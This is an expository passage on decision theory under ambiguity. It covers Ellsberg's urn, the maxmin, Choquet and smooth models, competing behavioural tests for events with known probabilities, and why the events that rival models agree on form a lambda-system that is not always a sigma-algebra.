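# Events with known and unknown probabilities in models of ambiguity, and expected uncertain utility theory

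## What is the difference between a known and an unknown probability?

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, among options whose results depend on facts they do not yet have. Someone who bets on a fair coin can say that heads has probability one half, and the standard theory combines that number with the value she puts on the prizes. Nobody can give such a number with much confidence for the outcome of a war or the default rate on a new kind of loan. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and since the 1980s they have built a family of theories to describe choice under it. A few start by separating events whose probability the decision maker can state from those whose probability she cannot. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer set out one of these theories in *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory* (2014).

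### Knight's distinction

Discussions of this difference usually start with the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is close to unique. Knight used the distinction to explain profit. He argued that it can come only from unmeasurable uncertainty, because a firm can insure against a measurable risk and count the premium as an ordinary cost.

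Later writers have often read more into this. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) took Knight to mean that numerical probabilities do not apply under uncertainty. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) reject that reading in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, and Knight's text supports them. Knight wrote that for a single case there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty. The individual expresses his opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels toward it as toward any other probability. Under Knight's uncertainty, the number lacks only an outside basis. John Maynard Keynes went further, arguing in the same year as Knight that most probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. Keynes thought that when we set out for a walk, we sometimes cannot call rain more likely than not, less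 likely than not, or as likely as not.

Whether a person chooses as though she had a probability for an event is a separate question from whether that probability has an objective basis. Modern theories of ambiguity are about her choices.

### Savage's framework

The language for describing those choices comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. A *state* of the world is a description of everything that bears on the decision, and an *event* is a set of states. An *act* is an option, described as a function that gives an outcome for each state. If f and g are acts and E is an event, then fEg is the act that gives the same outcomes as f on E and the same outcomes as g everywhere else. For example, if f pays $100 in every state, g pays nothing in any state, and E is rain tomorrow, then fEg is a $100 bet on rain.

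Savage stated a list of axioms about preferences between acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she had a single probability measure p over events and a utility function u over outcomes, and ranked each act f by

∫ u(f) dp,

the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is *subjective expected utility*. The probability is subjective because two people may satisfy every axiom and still hold different measures p. For each of them, though, p is unique. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, points out how strong this is as advice: whatever a person's philosophy of probability, if she accepts the axioms she ought to act as if she held one definite belief.

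The axiom that matters most here is the *sure-thing principle*, which Savage numbered P2. For any event E and any acts f, g, h and h′:

fEh is at least as good as gEh if and only if fEh′ is at least as good as gEh′.

In words, if two acts have the same outcomes outside E, a person's preference between them should not depend on what those common outcomes are. Another axiom, P4, requires that the event on which she would rather stake a prize not depend on the prize. This allows an observer to compare beliefs. If she would rather stake $100 on A than on B, she must think A more likely.

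Ellsberg discussed an example from the economist George Shackle in which the captains of two cricket teams throw a die. Australia bats first if it lands on one, and England bats first otherwise. Shackle thought the only meaningful answer to who will bat first was "We do not know." Ellsberg thought most of us could say more, because we would bet on England and give good odds. But he also recognized that a choice between bets can have more than one explanation. Suppose the captains toss a coin instead, and someone is indifferent between betting on England and betting on Australia. That person might give each side probability one half, or might be considering only the worst outcome, which is the same in both bets. To establish a probability, an observer has to check a whole pattern of choices against the axioms.

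### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg then described a pattern that fails the check. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The decision maker considers four bets on the draw of one ball.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
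| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose the bet on red over the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow. The bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while the bet on black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while the bet on red or yellow could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1. Economists call this preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

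Now suppose the decision maker did have probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Her two choices would give

r > b, from preferring red to black;

b + y > r + y, and so b > r, from preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.

No numbers satisfy both lines. The argument assumes only that she bets on whichever event she thinks more likely, so it doesn't depend on the figure of 30 red balls or on any particular utility function. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. The first two bets both pay $0 on yellow, and the last two both pay $100. The two choices are otherwise identical, so the principle requires a person who picks red in the first to pick red-or-yellow in the second. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, although the behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

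A defender of Savage can reply that the decision maker has no reason to favour either black or yellow, so she should split the remaining 2/3 evenly between them. That gives black probability 1/3, the same as red, and makes her indifferent within each pair of bets. The defender is therefore recommending different choices, without explaining the usual ones.

Howard Raiffa raised a sharper objection in 1961. If you prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, then presumably you would prefer a coin toss between your two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets you turned down. Yet whichever ball comes out, each coin toss wins the $100 with probability one half. Raiffa concluded that "Something must give!", as Machina and Siniscalchi report. But the presumed preference between the coin tosses need not hold. A black ball wins the bet on black and loses the bet on red or yellow,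 so tossing a coin between these two cancels out the unknown mixture of colours. Someone who dislikes not knowing the mixture therefore has a reason to prefer the coin toss to either bet alone. Raiffa's argument works only for people who judge the toss by judging its two bets separately, and assuming that people do this is close to assuming the principle in dispute. Formenti holds that the usual choices are defensible on reflection, at least when the stakes are high enough.

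### Which events in the urn have known probabilities?

Three colours make eight events, including the impossible event and the certain one. Four have known probabilities: the impossible event (0), red (1/3), black-or-yellow (2/3) and the certain event (1). The probabilities of the other four (black, yellow, red-or-black and red-or-yellow) are unknown.

The collection of four known events contains the complement of each event and the union of any two. A collection of events that is closed under complements and countable unions is a *sigma-algebra*, and it is therefore also closed under intersections. Mathematicians ordinarily define probability on sigma-algebras, and this one has an ordinary probability measure that assigns 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black-or-yellow, for a total of 1.

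To give numbers to all eight events without pretending to know too much, one can relax the rule that probabilities add up. A *capacity* ν assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never less to a larger event than to a smaller one inside it. Nothing else is required. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example for the urn:

- red 1/3, black 1/6, yellow 1/6;
- black-or-yellow 2/3, red-or-black 1/2, red-or-yellow 1/2.

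The weights on black and yellow add up to 1/3, but the event black-or-yellow gets 2/3. The decision maker is sure that the missing 1/3 belongs to the pair but does not know how to divide it between the two colors. The weights on red and black-or-yellow still add up to 1.

A person is *probabilistically sophisticated* if she judges acts only by the probability distribution of their outcomes. Gul's lecture slides break this into three steps: the person assigns probabilities to the events, uses them to turn each act into a lottery, and then ranks the lotteries. The condition separates belief from taste, because she need not rank the lotteries by expected utility, and so it is weaker than Savage's theory. It still rules out the usual choices in the urn example, because the two lines of algebra above apply to anyone who assigns probabilities to the three colours. Writers on financial risk call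 the same property *law invariance*.

### Four standard models

Theorists have mostly responded to Ellsberg by replacing the single measure p with something less restrictive. Four formulas come up often. In each, u is a utility function over outcomes, as before.

**Maxmin expected utility**, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), uses a set C of probability measures:

V(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dp : p ∈ C }.

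The decision maker calculates the expected utility of the act under every measure she considers possible, and values the act at the lowest. For the urn, C might contain every measure that gives red 1/3. A bet on black is worth nothing, as if the urn held no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, as if it held no yellow ones, so adding a prize on yellow to a bet on red does not raise its value. A narrower set also produces the usual choices, provided that red stays at 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

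**Alpha-maxmin** mixes the worst case with the best:

V(f) = α · min { ∫ u(f) dp : p ∈ C } + (1 − α) · max { ∫ u(f) dp : p ∈ C }.

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case, though some writers use it for the weight on the best case. With the widest set C for the urn, any α above one half produces Ellsberg's pattern. Machina and Siniscalchi warn against calling α a measure of ambiguity aversion, because choices do not in general determine α and C separately. For example, a decision maker with α = 2/3 and the widest set makes the same choices in the urn as a pure maxmin decision maker who believes that black has a probability between 2/9 and 4/9.

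**Choquet expected utility**, from Schmeidler (1989), keeps one set function and gives up additivity:

V(f) = ∫ u(f) dν, where ν is a capacity.

Choquet's integral ranks an act's outcomes from best to worst. The best outcome is weighted by the capacity of its event, and each later outcome by the amount the capacity grows when its event joins those already counted. The weights therefore sum to 1. If each outcome were instead multiplied by the capacity of its own event and the results added, an act could be valued above a sure payment that beats it in every state. For example, if ν gives each colour 1/2, an act that pays 7 on red, 8 on black and 9 on yellow would be valued at 12, more than a sure payment of 10. Under Choquet's definition, the value of a bet that pays a prize or nothing is the capacity of the winning event.

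**The smooth model**, from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), puts probabilities on the probabilities:

V(f) = ∫ φ( ∫ u(f) dp ) dM(p).

The decision maker has a second-order belief M about which probability measure p is right. She computes expected utility under each p, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and averages these values using M. If φ is linear, the model reduces to Savage's theory. If φ is concave, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one p to another.

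The table gives the values of the four bets when winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use the widest set C, and the Choquet row uses the capacity listed earlier. In the smooth row, φ is the square root, and M gives equal weight to an urn with no yellow balls and an urn with no black balls. Squaring the results puts them on the same scale as the other rows.

| Model | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
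|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Choquet | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Smooth | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.62 | 2/3 |

Every row fits the usual choices, and two rows are identical, so these four bets alone are not enough to identify the right model. The first and last columns are the same in every row because all four models reduce to ordinary expected utility on events with known probabilities. The models differ only in how they treat other events.

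### Model-certain events

The same division arises in insurance. An insurer may have enough data on ordinary property claims to estimate their distribution with confidence, but also hold a stock whose history is too short for that. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, call the events tied to losses like those on the property claims the "model-certain source". An event is *model-certain* if every probability model under consideration gives it the same probability. All other events are *model-uncertain*. In the urn, red is model-certain because it has probability 1/3 under all 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow, while black is model-uncertain.

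Shen and colleagues use "model uncertainty", "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms, which is common practice even though it goes beyond what Knight wrote. Formenti distinguishes a further concern, misspecification, which is the possibility that none of the models under consideration is right. This can't happen with the urn, since one of the 61 mixtures must be the true one, but it could easily happen with a bank's model of mortgage defaults.

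Gul and Pesendorfer's theory is based on the distinction between events with known and unknown probabilities. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility*, a later paper that builds on theirs, describes a decision maker who is not comfortable assigning a precise probability to every event, but who has precise probabilities for a rich collection of events. Gul and Pesendorfer published their theory in 2014 as "expected uncertain utility", but some papers, including one by Shen and colleagues, call it "expected uncertainty utility".

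In the urn experiment, the experimenter determines which events have known probabilities by announcing that 30 balls are red. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no such announcement. A statistician might use data to identify these events, while a theorist might try to infer them from the decision maker's preferences, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, and the two methods may give different answers. Under either method, most acts will depend on events without known probabilities. A theory that starts from known probabilities therefore has to specify who decides which events have them, and how to value an act whose outcome depends on an event that does not.

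## How can choices reveal which events have known probabilities?

The simplest approach is for the modeller to specify which events have known probabilities. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed two-stage acts, in which a horse race determines which lottery ticket a person gets and a roulette wheel determines what the ticket pays. The modeller states the wheel's probabilities, so only beliefs about the horses have to be inferred from preferences. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker (1992) used Savage's acts, without a roulette wheel. They listed certain events as unambiguous at the outset, applied Savage-style axioms to acts that depend only on those events, and used a capacity for the rest.

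A modeller can reasonably stipulate which events have known probabilities when an experimenter has counted the balls in the urn. But stipulation describes people's beliefs less well, since two people facing the same urn may attach probabilities to different events. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, recalls the reactions that Ellsberg collected from well-known theorists. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Savage himself did so "sadly but persistently". If Samuelson gives black a probability of 1/3, a modeller who lists black as ambiguous misdescribes his beliefs.

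Epstein and Zhang (2001), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, wanted to use preferences to identify which events have probabilities and what those probabilities are. They looked for a test that an observer could apply to one event at a time, using only choices between acts, without first assuming maxmin, Choquet or any other formula. Several such tests now exist, and they give the same answer for Ellsberg's urn but different answers in many other cases.

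### Zhang's test and the ideal event

Savage imposed the sure-thing principle on every event. A natural way to weaken his theory is to look for the particular events on which the principle holds. Write f ≽ g for "f is at least as good as g" and Tᶜ for the complement of T. Jiankang Zhang (2002) counts an event T as unambiguous if, for all acts f and g and all outcomes z and z′,

fTz ≽ gTz implies fTz′ ≽ gTz′,

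and if the same holds with Tᶜ in place of T. The acts fTz and gTz differ only on T and pay the same fixed prize z everywhere else. Changing that prize must not reverse the person's preference between them.

If a maxmin decision maker considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible, she values an act at one third of its utility on red plus two thirds of its utility on black or yellow, whichever is lower. When two acts pay the same prize on red, changing that prize changes both values by the same amount. The same is true when both acts pay a single common prize on black and yellow, so red passes. Black fails because changing the common prize on yellow reverses the preference in Ellsberg's pattern, and this decision maker shows the same reversal when black and yellow are swapped.

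Gul and Pesendorfer use a stricter test, in which the common part of the two acts can be any act at all and not just a fixed prize. An event E is *ideal* if, for all acts f, g, h and h′,

fEh ≽ gEh implies fEh′ ≽ gEh′, and

hEf ≽ hEg implies h′Ef ≽ h′Eg.

The acts in the upper line differ only on E, and those in the lower line differ only outside E. Every ideal event passes Zhang's test, because a fixed prize is one kind of act.

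Dominiak and Schipper (2019), in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, use the same two-sided condition, which they trace to Sarin and Wakker and to a 1999 paper by Klaus Nehring. They also give a quick way to check it for a Choquet decision maker. An event E satisfies the condition exactly when

ν(F) = ν(F ∩ E) + ν(F ∩ Eᶜ) for every event F.

Red satisfies this condition under the capacity from the previous section. For example, red-or-black has weight 1/2, which equals 1/3 for red plus 1/6 for black. Black does not satisfy it, because the weight on black-or-yellow is greater than the sum of the weights on black and yellow. Dominiak and Schipper point out that checking whether the weights on E and Eᶜ add up to 1 is enough only if the capacity is convex or concave.

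An example in *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility* (Amarante and Filiz, 2004) shows why the definition needs both lines. A maxmin decision maker faces a random number between 0 and 1 and considers two probability measures. One is uniform, and the other has density 3/2 below 1/3 and density 3/4 above it. Let A be the event that the number is below 1/4. Both measures are uniform within A, so her ranking of acts that differ only on A depends only on their average utility there, and A therefore satisfies the upper line.

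The following two acts differ only outside A, and their payoffs are in units of utility. The first pays 1 when the number is above 1/3 and 0 when it is between 1/4 and 1/3. The second pays 0.85 whenever the number is above 1/4. If both pay 0 on A, the first has value 0.5 and the second 0.531. If both pay 2 on A, the first has value 1.167 and the second 1.138. The preference reverses because the larger payoff on A changes which measure is the worst case. A therefore fails the condition on the lower line. This is the right result if the aim is to find events with known probabilities, since A has probability 1/4 under one measure and 3/8 under the other.

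Amarante and Filiz nevertheless ask why both an event and its complement should have to pass the test, and say they have no clear answer. A test for known probabilities has to treat the two alike, because anyone who can state the probability of an event can also state the probability of its complement. But if "unambiguous" means only that a person's choices within an event don't depend on what happens elsewhere, then the event A qualifies.

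### Swapping two prizes

Both of these tests also exclude behaviour that has nothing to do with unknown probabilities. Suppose one ticket is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered tickets. One act pays $5 whichever ticket is drawn. Another pays nothing on ticket 1, $25 on tickets 2 to 11, and $5 on tickets 12 to 100. Many people choose the sure $5. If both acts instead pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100, many of the same people switch to the act with the $25 prize. This is Savage's ticket version of the Allais paradox. The event "12 to 100" has a known probability of 0.89, but it fails Zhang's test because changing the prize on it reverses the preference.

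Someone who squares probabilities makes these choices. Suppose her preferences follow the Choquet model with ν = p², where p is the ordinary probability, and that $25 has utility 2 and $5 has utility 1. The first two acts are worth 1 and 0.990 to her, and the altered acts 0.012 and 0.020. She is probabilistically sophisticated because she knows every probability and uses nothing else about the events to rank acts.

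Epstein and Zhang wanted to keep such a person's events on the unambiguous side, so they restricted the comparison. An event T is unambiguous in their sense if, for all disjoint events A and B inside Tᶜ, all acts h, and all outcomes x\*, x, z and z′, the ranking

(x\* on A, x on B, h on the rest of Tᶜ, z on T) ≽ (x on A, x\* on B, h on the rest of Tᶜ, z on T)

implies the same ranking with z′ in place of z, and if the same condition holds with T and Tᶜ exchanged.

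The two acts differ only in that the prizes on A and B are swapped. If x\* is the better prize, a person who prefers the first act would rather have it on A than on B, which suggests that she thinks A is more likely. Changing the prize on T should not affect that judgement if T is unambiguous. In the Allais example, one act pays $5 on both events, while the other pays nothing on the first event and $25 on the second. Swapping prizes does not turn one act into the other, so the test does not apply. When two acts do differ by a swap, someone who relies only on probabilities wants the better prize on the more probable event, whatever T pays, so all of her events pass the test.

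In Ellsberg's urn, black fails this test. Let A be red, B be yellow, x\* be the $100 prize and x be nothing. When the prize on black changes from nothing to $100, the maxmin decision maker switches from preferring the bet on red to preferring the bet on yellow. Red passes, because she is indifferent between having the $100 prize on black and having it on yellow, whatever red pays. Epstein and Zhang note that Ellsberg's two choices alone do not determine whether red passes, because that depends on further choices like these.

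Epstein and Zhang's main theorem assumes Savage's axiom P3, which says that improving the prize on any event that matters to a person makes the act better for her, whatever it gives on other events. If she also satisfies five more axioms, there is a unique probability measure on the unambiguous events, and she is probabilistically sophisticated when choosing among acts that depend only on those events. Apart from P3, the theorem doesn't restrict how she values other acts. Kopylov proved two related results, which give expected utility on the events that pass Zhang's test and probabilistic sophistication on those that pass Epstein and Zhang's.

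Ambiguous events can pass the test when there are few events. If an urn contains only red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and a person can bet only on the colour, both colours pass because fixing the prize on one colour leaves no prizes to swap. A second urn with known proportions can reveal the ambiguity, because the person may prefer to bet on the known urn. Epstein and Zhang construct preferences that are probabilistically sophisticated within each urn, although every non-trivial event in the unknown urn fails their test. An observer who saw only the bets on the unknown urn would class all of its events as unambiguous. Epstein and Zhang accept this as natural for a definition based on behaviour, and it is hard to see how such a definition could avoid it.

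### Comparing a person with an expected utility maximiser

Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci (2002) begin with ambiguity aversion instead of ambiguity. They compare a person with an expected utility maximiser who has the same tastes for prizes. The person is ambiguity averse if, whenever the expected utility maximiser likes a sure prize at least as much as some act, she does too. An event is unambiguous if the two of them value bets on it in the same way. For a maxmin decision maker this reduces to a simple equation. Writing V(T) for the value of a bet on T, with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the event T is unambiguous when

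V(T) + V(Tᶜ) = 1.

In the urn, red gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and passes. Black gives 0 + 1/3 and fails.

Suppose a person values a bet by squaring its probability of winning. A bet on heads in a fair coin toss is worth 1/4 to her, and so is a bet on tails, so this approach classifies heads as ambiguous even though the coin is fair. Epstein and Zhang object that the definition treats Allais-type choices as a reaction to ambiguity, and that it applies only to people who are ambiguity averse throughout or ambiguity loving throughout. But they acknowledge assuming that a person who turns acts into lotteries values those lotteries just as she would if someone had told her the probabilities. Someone making Allais's choices might distrust what the experimenter said about the tickets, and choices from a single urn cannot show whether she does.

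A related approach, from Nehring and from Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci, looks for the part of a preference that ambiguity does not affect. Call f unambiguously better than g if the person still prefers f after mixing both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. This part of her preference corresponds to a set of probability measures, and f is unambiguously at least as good as g when it has at least as much expected utility under every measure in the set. For a maxmin decision maker, the set is the set C in her formula. An event T is then unambiguous if

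P(T) = Q(T) for all P and Q in C.

This is the agreement test, and it matches the definition of a model-certain event, with C as the probability models under consideration.

We can test whether an event T has an agreed probability by mixing two acts with a bet on T, in the same proportion, and checking whether their ranking changes. If T has an agreed probability, the bet adds the same amount to the value of both acts, so their ranking cannot change. In the urn, black fails this test. The maxmin decision maker prefers a sure payoff of 0.1 to a bet on yellow, which she values at 0. Her preference reverses when each is mixed half-and-half with a bet on black. The mixture with the bet on yellow pays 1/2 unless the ball is red, so she values it at 1/3, while she values the mixture with the sure payoff at only 0.05. The reversal occurs because the bets on black and yellow hedge each other. A bet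 on red cannot reverse her preference, because red has an agreed probability.

Nehring's 1999 paper can therefore be credited with two tests, the two-sided sure-thing condition and the agreement test. They coincide for a Choquet decision maker but can differ sharply under maxmin.

### Ellsberg's pattern among unambiguous events

Nehring's *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?* (2006) showed that a person with well-behaved preferences can make Ellsberg's choices on events that Epstein and Zhang classify as unambiguous. Amarante and Filiz reproduce one of his constructions, and adding a coin to it makes the problem easy to see.

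Suppose a maxmin decision maker thinks that a drug trial will succeed with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She has a definite probability for everything else given success, and for everything else given failure. If an act has expected utility a given success and b given failure, she values it at

min { γa + (1 − γ)b : 0.4 ≤ γ ≤ 0.6 }.

When the payoffs after failure are fixed, a higher a always raises the value, so her ranking of acts that differ only after success depends on a alone. The same argument works for failure. The event "success" therefore passes both Zhang's test and Epstein and Zhang's, and it is also an ideal event. But she has no definite probability for it, and bets on success and on failure are each worth 0.4.

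Suppose she also tosses a fair coin unrelated to the drug. Heads has probability 1/2 under every measure she considers, and it passes both Zhang's test and Epstein and Zhang's. Bets on heads and tails are worth 0.5 each. She prefers betting on heads to betting on success, and betting on tails to betting on failure. She cannot have probabilities for all four events, because those of heads and tails would have to add up to more than those of success and failure, and each pair must add up to 1.

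This does not refute Epstein and Zhang's theorem, because she violates one of its axioms. Their axiom of small unambiguous event continuity requires, roughly, that she can divide unambiguous events into unambiguous pieces so small that changing the prize on any one piece does not reverse a strict preference. She prefers a bet on success to nothing. If success is a single piece, replacing its prize with nothing leaves her with nothing, so to satisfy the axiom she would have to split success into smaller unambiguous events. She can't, because events such as "success and heads" fail Epstein and Zhang's test.

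Amarante and Filiz proved that this always happens under maxmin. They assume that the measures in C are countably additive, that none of them gives positive probability to a single state, and that C is "thin", which ensures that there are agreed events of every probability from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, an event T passes Epstein and Zhang's test if and only if the decision maker evaluates every act that is constant on T or on Tᶜ as though she did three things independently:

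- she chose the worst probability for T from an interval [α, β], with 0 < α ≤ β < 1;
- she chose the worst measure on T from a fixed set;
- she chose the worst measure on Tᶜ from another fixed set.

T also passes the agreement test only if α = β. When α < β, no smaller event inside T is unambiguous in Epstein and Zhang's sense. So under maxmin the continuity axiom rules out every unambiguous event on whose probability the measures disagree. Zhang's test and Epstein and Zhang's also admit the same events in this setting, although Zhang's is stricter in general. The person who squares probabilities does not contradict this, because although her preferences also have a maxmin form, her measures agree only on trivial events, so her set is not thin.

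If T is an agreed event, the decision maker finds an act's worst case on T and its worst case on Tᶜ separately, then averages the two using a single probability for T. She values acts in Ellsberg's urn this way when T is the event that a red ball is drawn.

Nehring finds counterexamples even where unambiguous events are plentiful, so he denies that the continuity axiom just guarantees a good supply of them. He concludes that the theorem does not adequately explain when the test delivers probabilities. The drug example supports him. Repeated coin tosses supply events with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all unambiguous by Epstein and Zhang's test. The example fails the requirement that success itself divide into smaller unambiguous events, but the case for thinking of success as ambiguous doesn't depend on whether it divides this way.

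Amarante and Filiz partly defend the other tests, which supporters of the agreement test may call too weak. The difference does not seem substantial to Amarante and Filiz. They argue that if T passes Epstein and Zhang's test, then the measures on T, the measures on Tᶜ, and the lowest and highest probabilities of T are enough to reconstruct the whole model. In their random-number example, this works for the event "below 1/3", whose probability is 1/3 under one measure and 1/2 under the other, but not for "below 1/4". This property is useful for simplifying a decision, but it only means that the problem can be separated into two parts at the event, which a person can do without knowing how likely the event is.

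### What can behaviour alone establish?

Nehring conjectured that any strictly behavioural method of identifying probabilistic beliefs, not just Epstein and Zhang's definition, will run into limits when ambiguity is present. He gave a more general reason in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). Ellsberg's choices may come from ambiguity, but they may also come from different attitudes to risk in different settings, or from a failure to use one's probabilities consistently, so formal inference from choices cannot by itself establish what lies behind them.

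This is still a conjecture as a claim about every possible definition. The agreement test identifies the right events in the drug example, and an observer can apply it through preferences. But it depends on mixing acts, which is easiest with Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel, whose probabilities the modeller stipulates. Ghirardato and colleagues showed how to construct mixtures from preferences instead, so the wheel is not needed. The worry about Allais-type choices remains, because the person who squares probabilities still has no non-trivial unambiguous events under this test. Epstein and Zhang's test gives the right answer for her but the wrong one in the drug example.

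One can also study choices without looking for beliefs behind them. Nehring cites Gul and Pesendorfer's essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) as a spirited defence of the idea that a representation is valuable partly for the interpretation it suggests. Someone who takes this view can define an event by the choices it supports and judge the definition by the theory it makes possible. This reply defends the use of ideal events as a tool, but it doesn't show that anyone knows their probabilities.

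Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2011), in *Definitions of ambiguous events and the smooth ambiguity model*, found a further difficulty in the smooth model. They start from Ellsberg's two-urn experiment and in effect count an event as ambiguous when the measures in the model give it different probabilities. Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition picks out the same events. The definitions in Zhang and in Epstein and Zhang do not, partly because they can treat a change in someone's attitude to ambiguity as ambiguity about the event. Suppose that rain has a known probability of 1/4, and that a person minds ambiguity less when she expects to be richer. A large prize on rain may then lead her to prefer an ambiguous bet on some other event to one with a known probability, and these definitions would count rain as ambiguous although she knows its probability.

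### Which test should one use?

The table applies four of the tests to the examples above. Ghirardato and Marinacci's test gives the same result as the agreement test in every row.

| Event and decision maker | Zhang | Epstein and Zhang | Ideal event | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in Ellsberg's urn, maxmin | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Black in Ellsberg's urn, maxmin | fails | fails | fails | fails |
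| Heads, for someone who squares probabilities | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Success of the drug (0.4 to 0.6), maxmin | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Heads, for the same person as the drug | passes | passes | fails | passes |

In the last row, heads has probability exactly 1/2 but is not ideal, because what the person receives after tails can hedge what she receives after heads. Suppose heads lets her choose between a bet that pays 1 if the drug succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a steady payoff of 0.45 either way. If tails pays nothing, these choices are worth 0.2 and 0.225, so she takes the steady payoff. If tails pays 1 when the drug fails and 0 when it succeeds, they are worth 0.5 and 0.425, so she takes the bet.

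An analyst measuring financial risk already has a set of probability models, so the agreement test is the right one, and there is little reason to infer from choices which events have known probabilities. In an experiment, stipulation is a sensible start if the experimenter checks whether subjects believe the announced probabilities. Epstein and Zhang's test suits a study that must separate Allais-type behaviour from ambiguity, but the researcher also needs evidence for their continuity axiom and for a stable attitude to ambiguity. Kopylov sets aside the definitions of Nehring and of Ghirardato and Marinacci as a basis for a general theory of subjective probability, because considerations other than Savage's postulates partly motivate them. The drug example suggests that drawing on those other considerations is an advantage.

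Zhang's test and the definition of an ideal event are used in theories that aim for expected utility on the events that qualify. Neither is enough without further axioms, since "success" passes both but has no probability. Gul and Pesendorfer add axioms requiring that bets on ideal events be consistent with one another and that ideal events be finely divisible. The person in the drug example does not satisfy these axioms. Their theory derives a probability from the ideal events and the axioms together.

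## Which events do rival probability models agree on?

Given a set C of probability models, an analyst can use the agreement test to collect every event E for which P(E) is the same under every model P in C. In Ellsberg's urn, these agreed events form a sigma-algebra. In general, they are only sure to have three properties:

- The whole state space S is an agreed event, because every model gives it probability 1.
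- If E is an agreed event, so is its complement, because P(Eᶜ) = 1 − P(E) under every model.
- If E₁, E₂, … are agreed events and no two of them overlap, their union is also an agreed event. Its probability is P(E₁) + P(E₂) + …, and each term is the same under every model.

A collection with these properties is a *lambda-system*, or Dynkin system. As *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains, a lambda-system is a sigma-algebra if it also contains the intersection of any two of its members. Agreed events can lack this last property. For any two events,

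P(A ∩ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∪ B).

If the models agree on the probabilities of A and B, the first two terms on the right are fixed, but the probabilities of the intersection and the union can still vary together from model to model.

### The four-colour urn

An urn holds 100 balls, each of them red, blue, green or yellow. There are 50 balls that are red or blue, and 50 that are red or green. If r balls are red, then 50 − r are blue, 50 − r are green, and the remaining r are yellow. Since r can be any whole number from 0 to 50, there are 51 possible models. Four colours make sixteen events:

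| Events | Number of balls |
|---|---|
| the impossible event | 0 |
| red or blue; red or green; blue or yellow; green or yellow | 50 |
| the certain event | 100 |
| red; yellow | r |
| blue; green | 50 − r |
| red or yellow | 2r |
| blue or green | 100 − 2r |
| all but red; all but yellow | 100 − r |
| all but blue; all but green | 50 + r |

Only the six events in the first three rows have known probabilities. "Red or blue" and "red or green" each have probability 1/2, but their intersection, red, can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. Their union, any color but yellow, can have any probability from 1/2 to 1. An algebra must contain the union and the intersection of any two of its members, so these six events are not an algebra, and therefore not a sigma-algebra.

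Tossing two coins gives the same structure. Red stands for two heads, yellow for two tails, and blue and green for the two ways the coins can differ. Each coin is fair, but nobody knows whether the coins are linked. They are independent if r is 25, always match if r is 50, and never match if r is 0. A bank faces a similar problem when it knows the distribution of each of two losses but not their joint distribution.

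Even two models can produce this result. Amarante (2003), in *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors*, gives an example that amounts to two versions of this urn, in which red has probability 1/8 and 3/8. He also considers a stricter rule that always produces a sigma-algebra. Let P\*(E) be the highest probability that any model gives to E, and keep an event A only if

P\*(B) = P\*(B ∩ A) + P\*(B ∩ Aᶜ) for every event B.

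In the example, only the impossible event and the certain event satisfy this rule, so it produces a sigma-algebra by excluding every event that would be useful to know about. "Red or blue" fails because it divides "red or green", which has probability 1/2, into red and green, whose highest probabilities are 3/8 each.

### Why intersections matter

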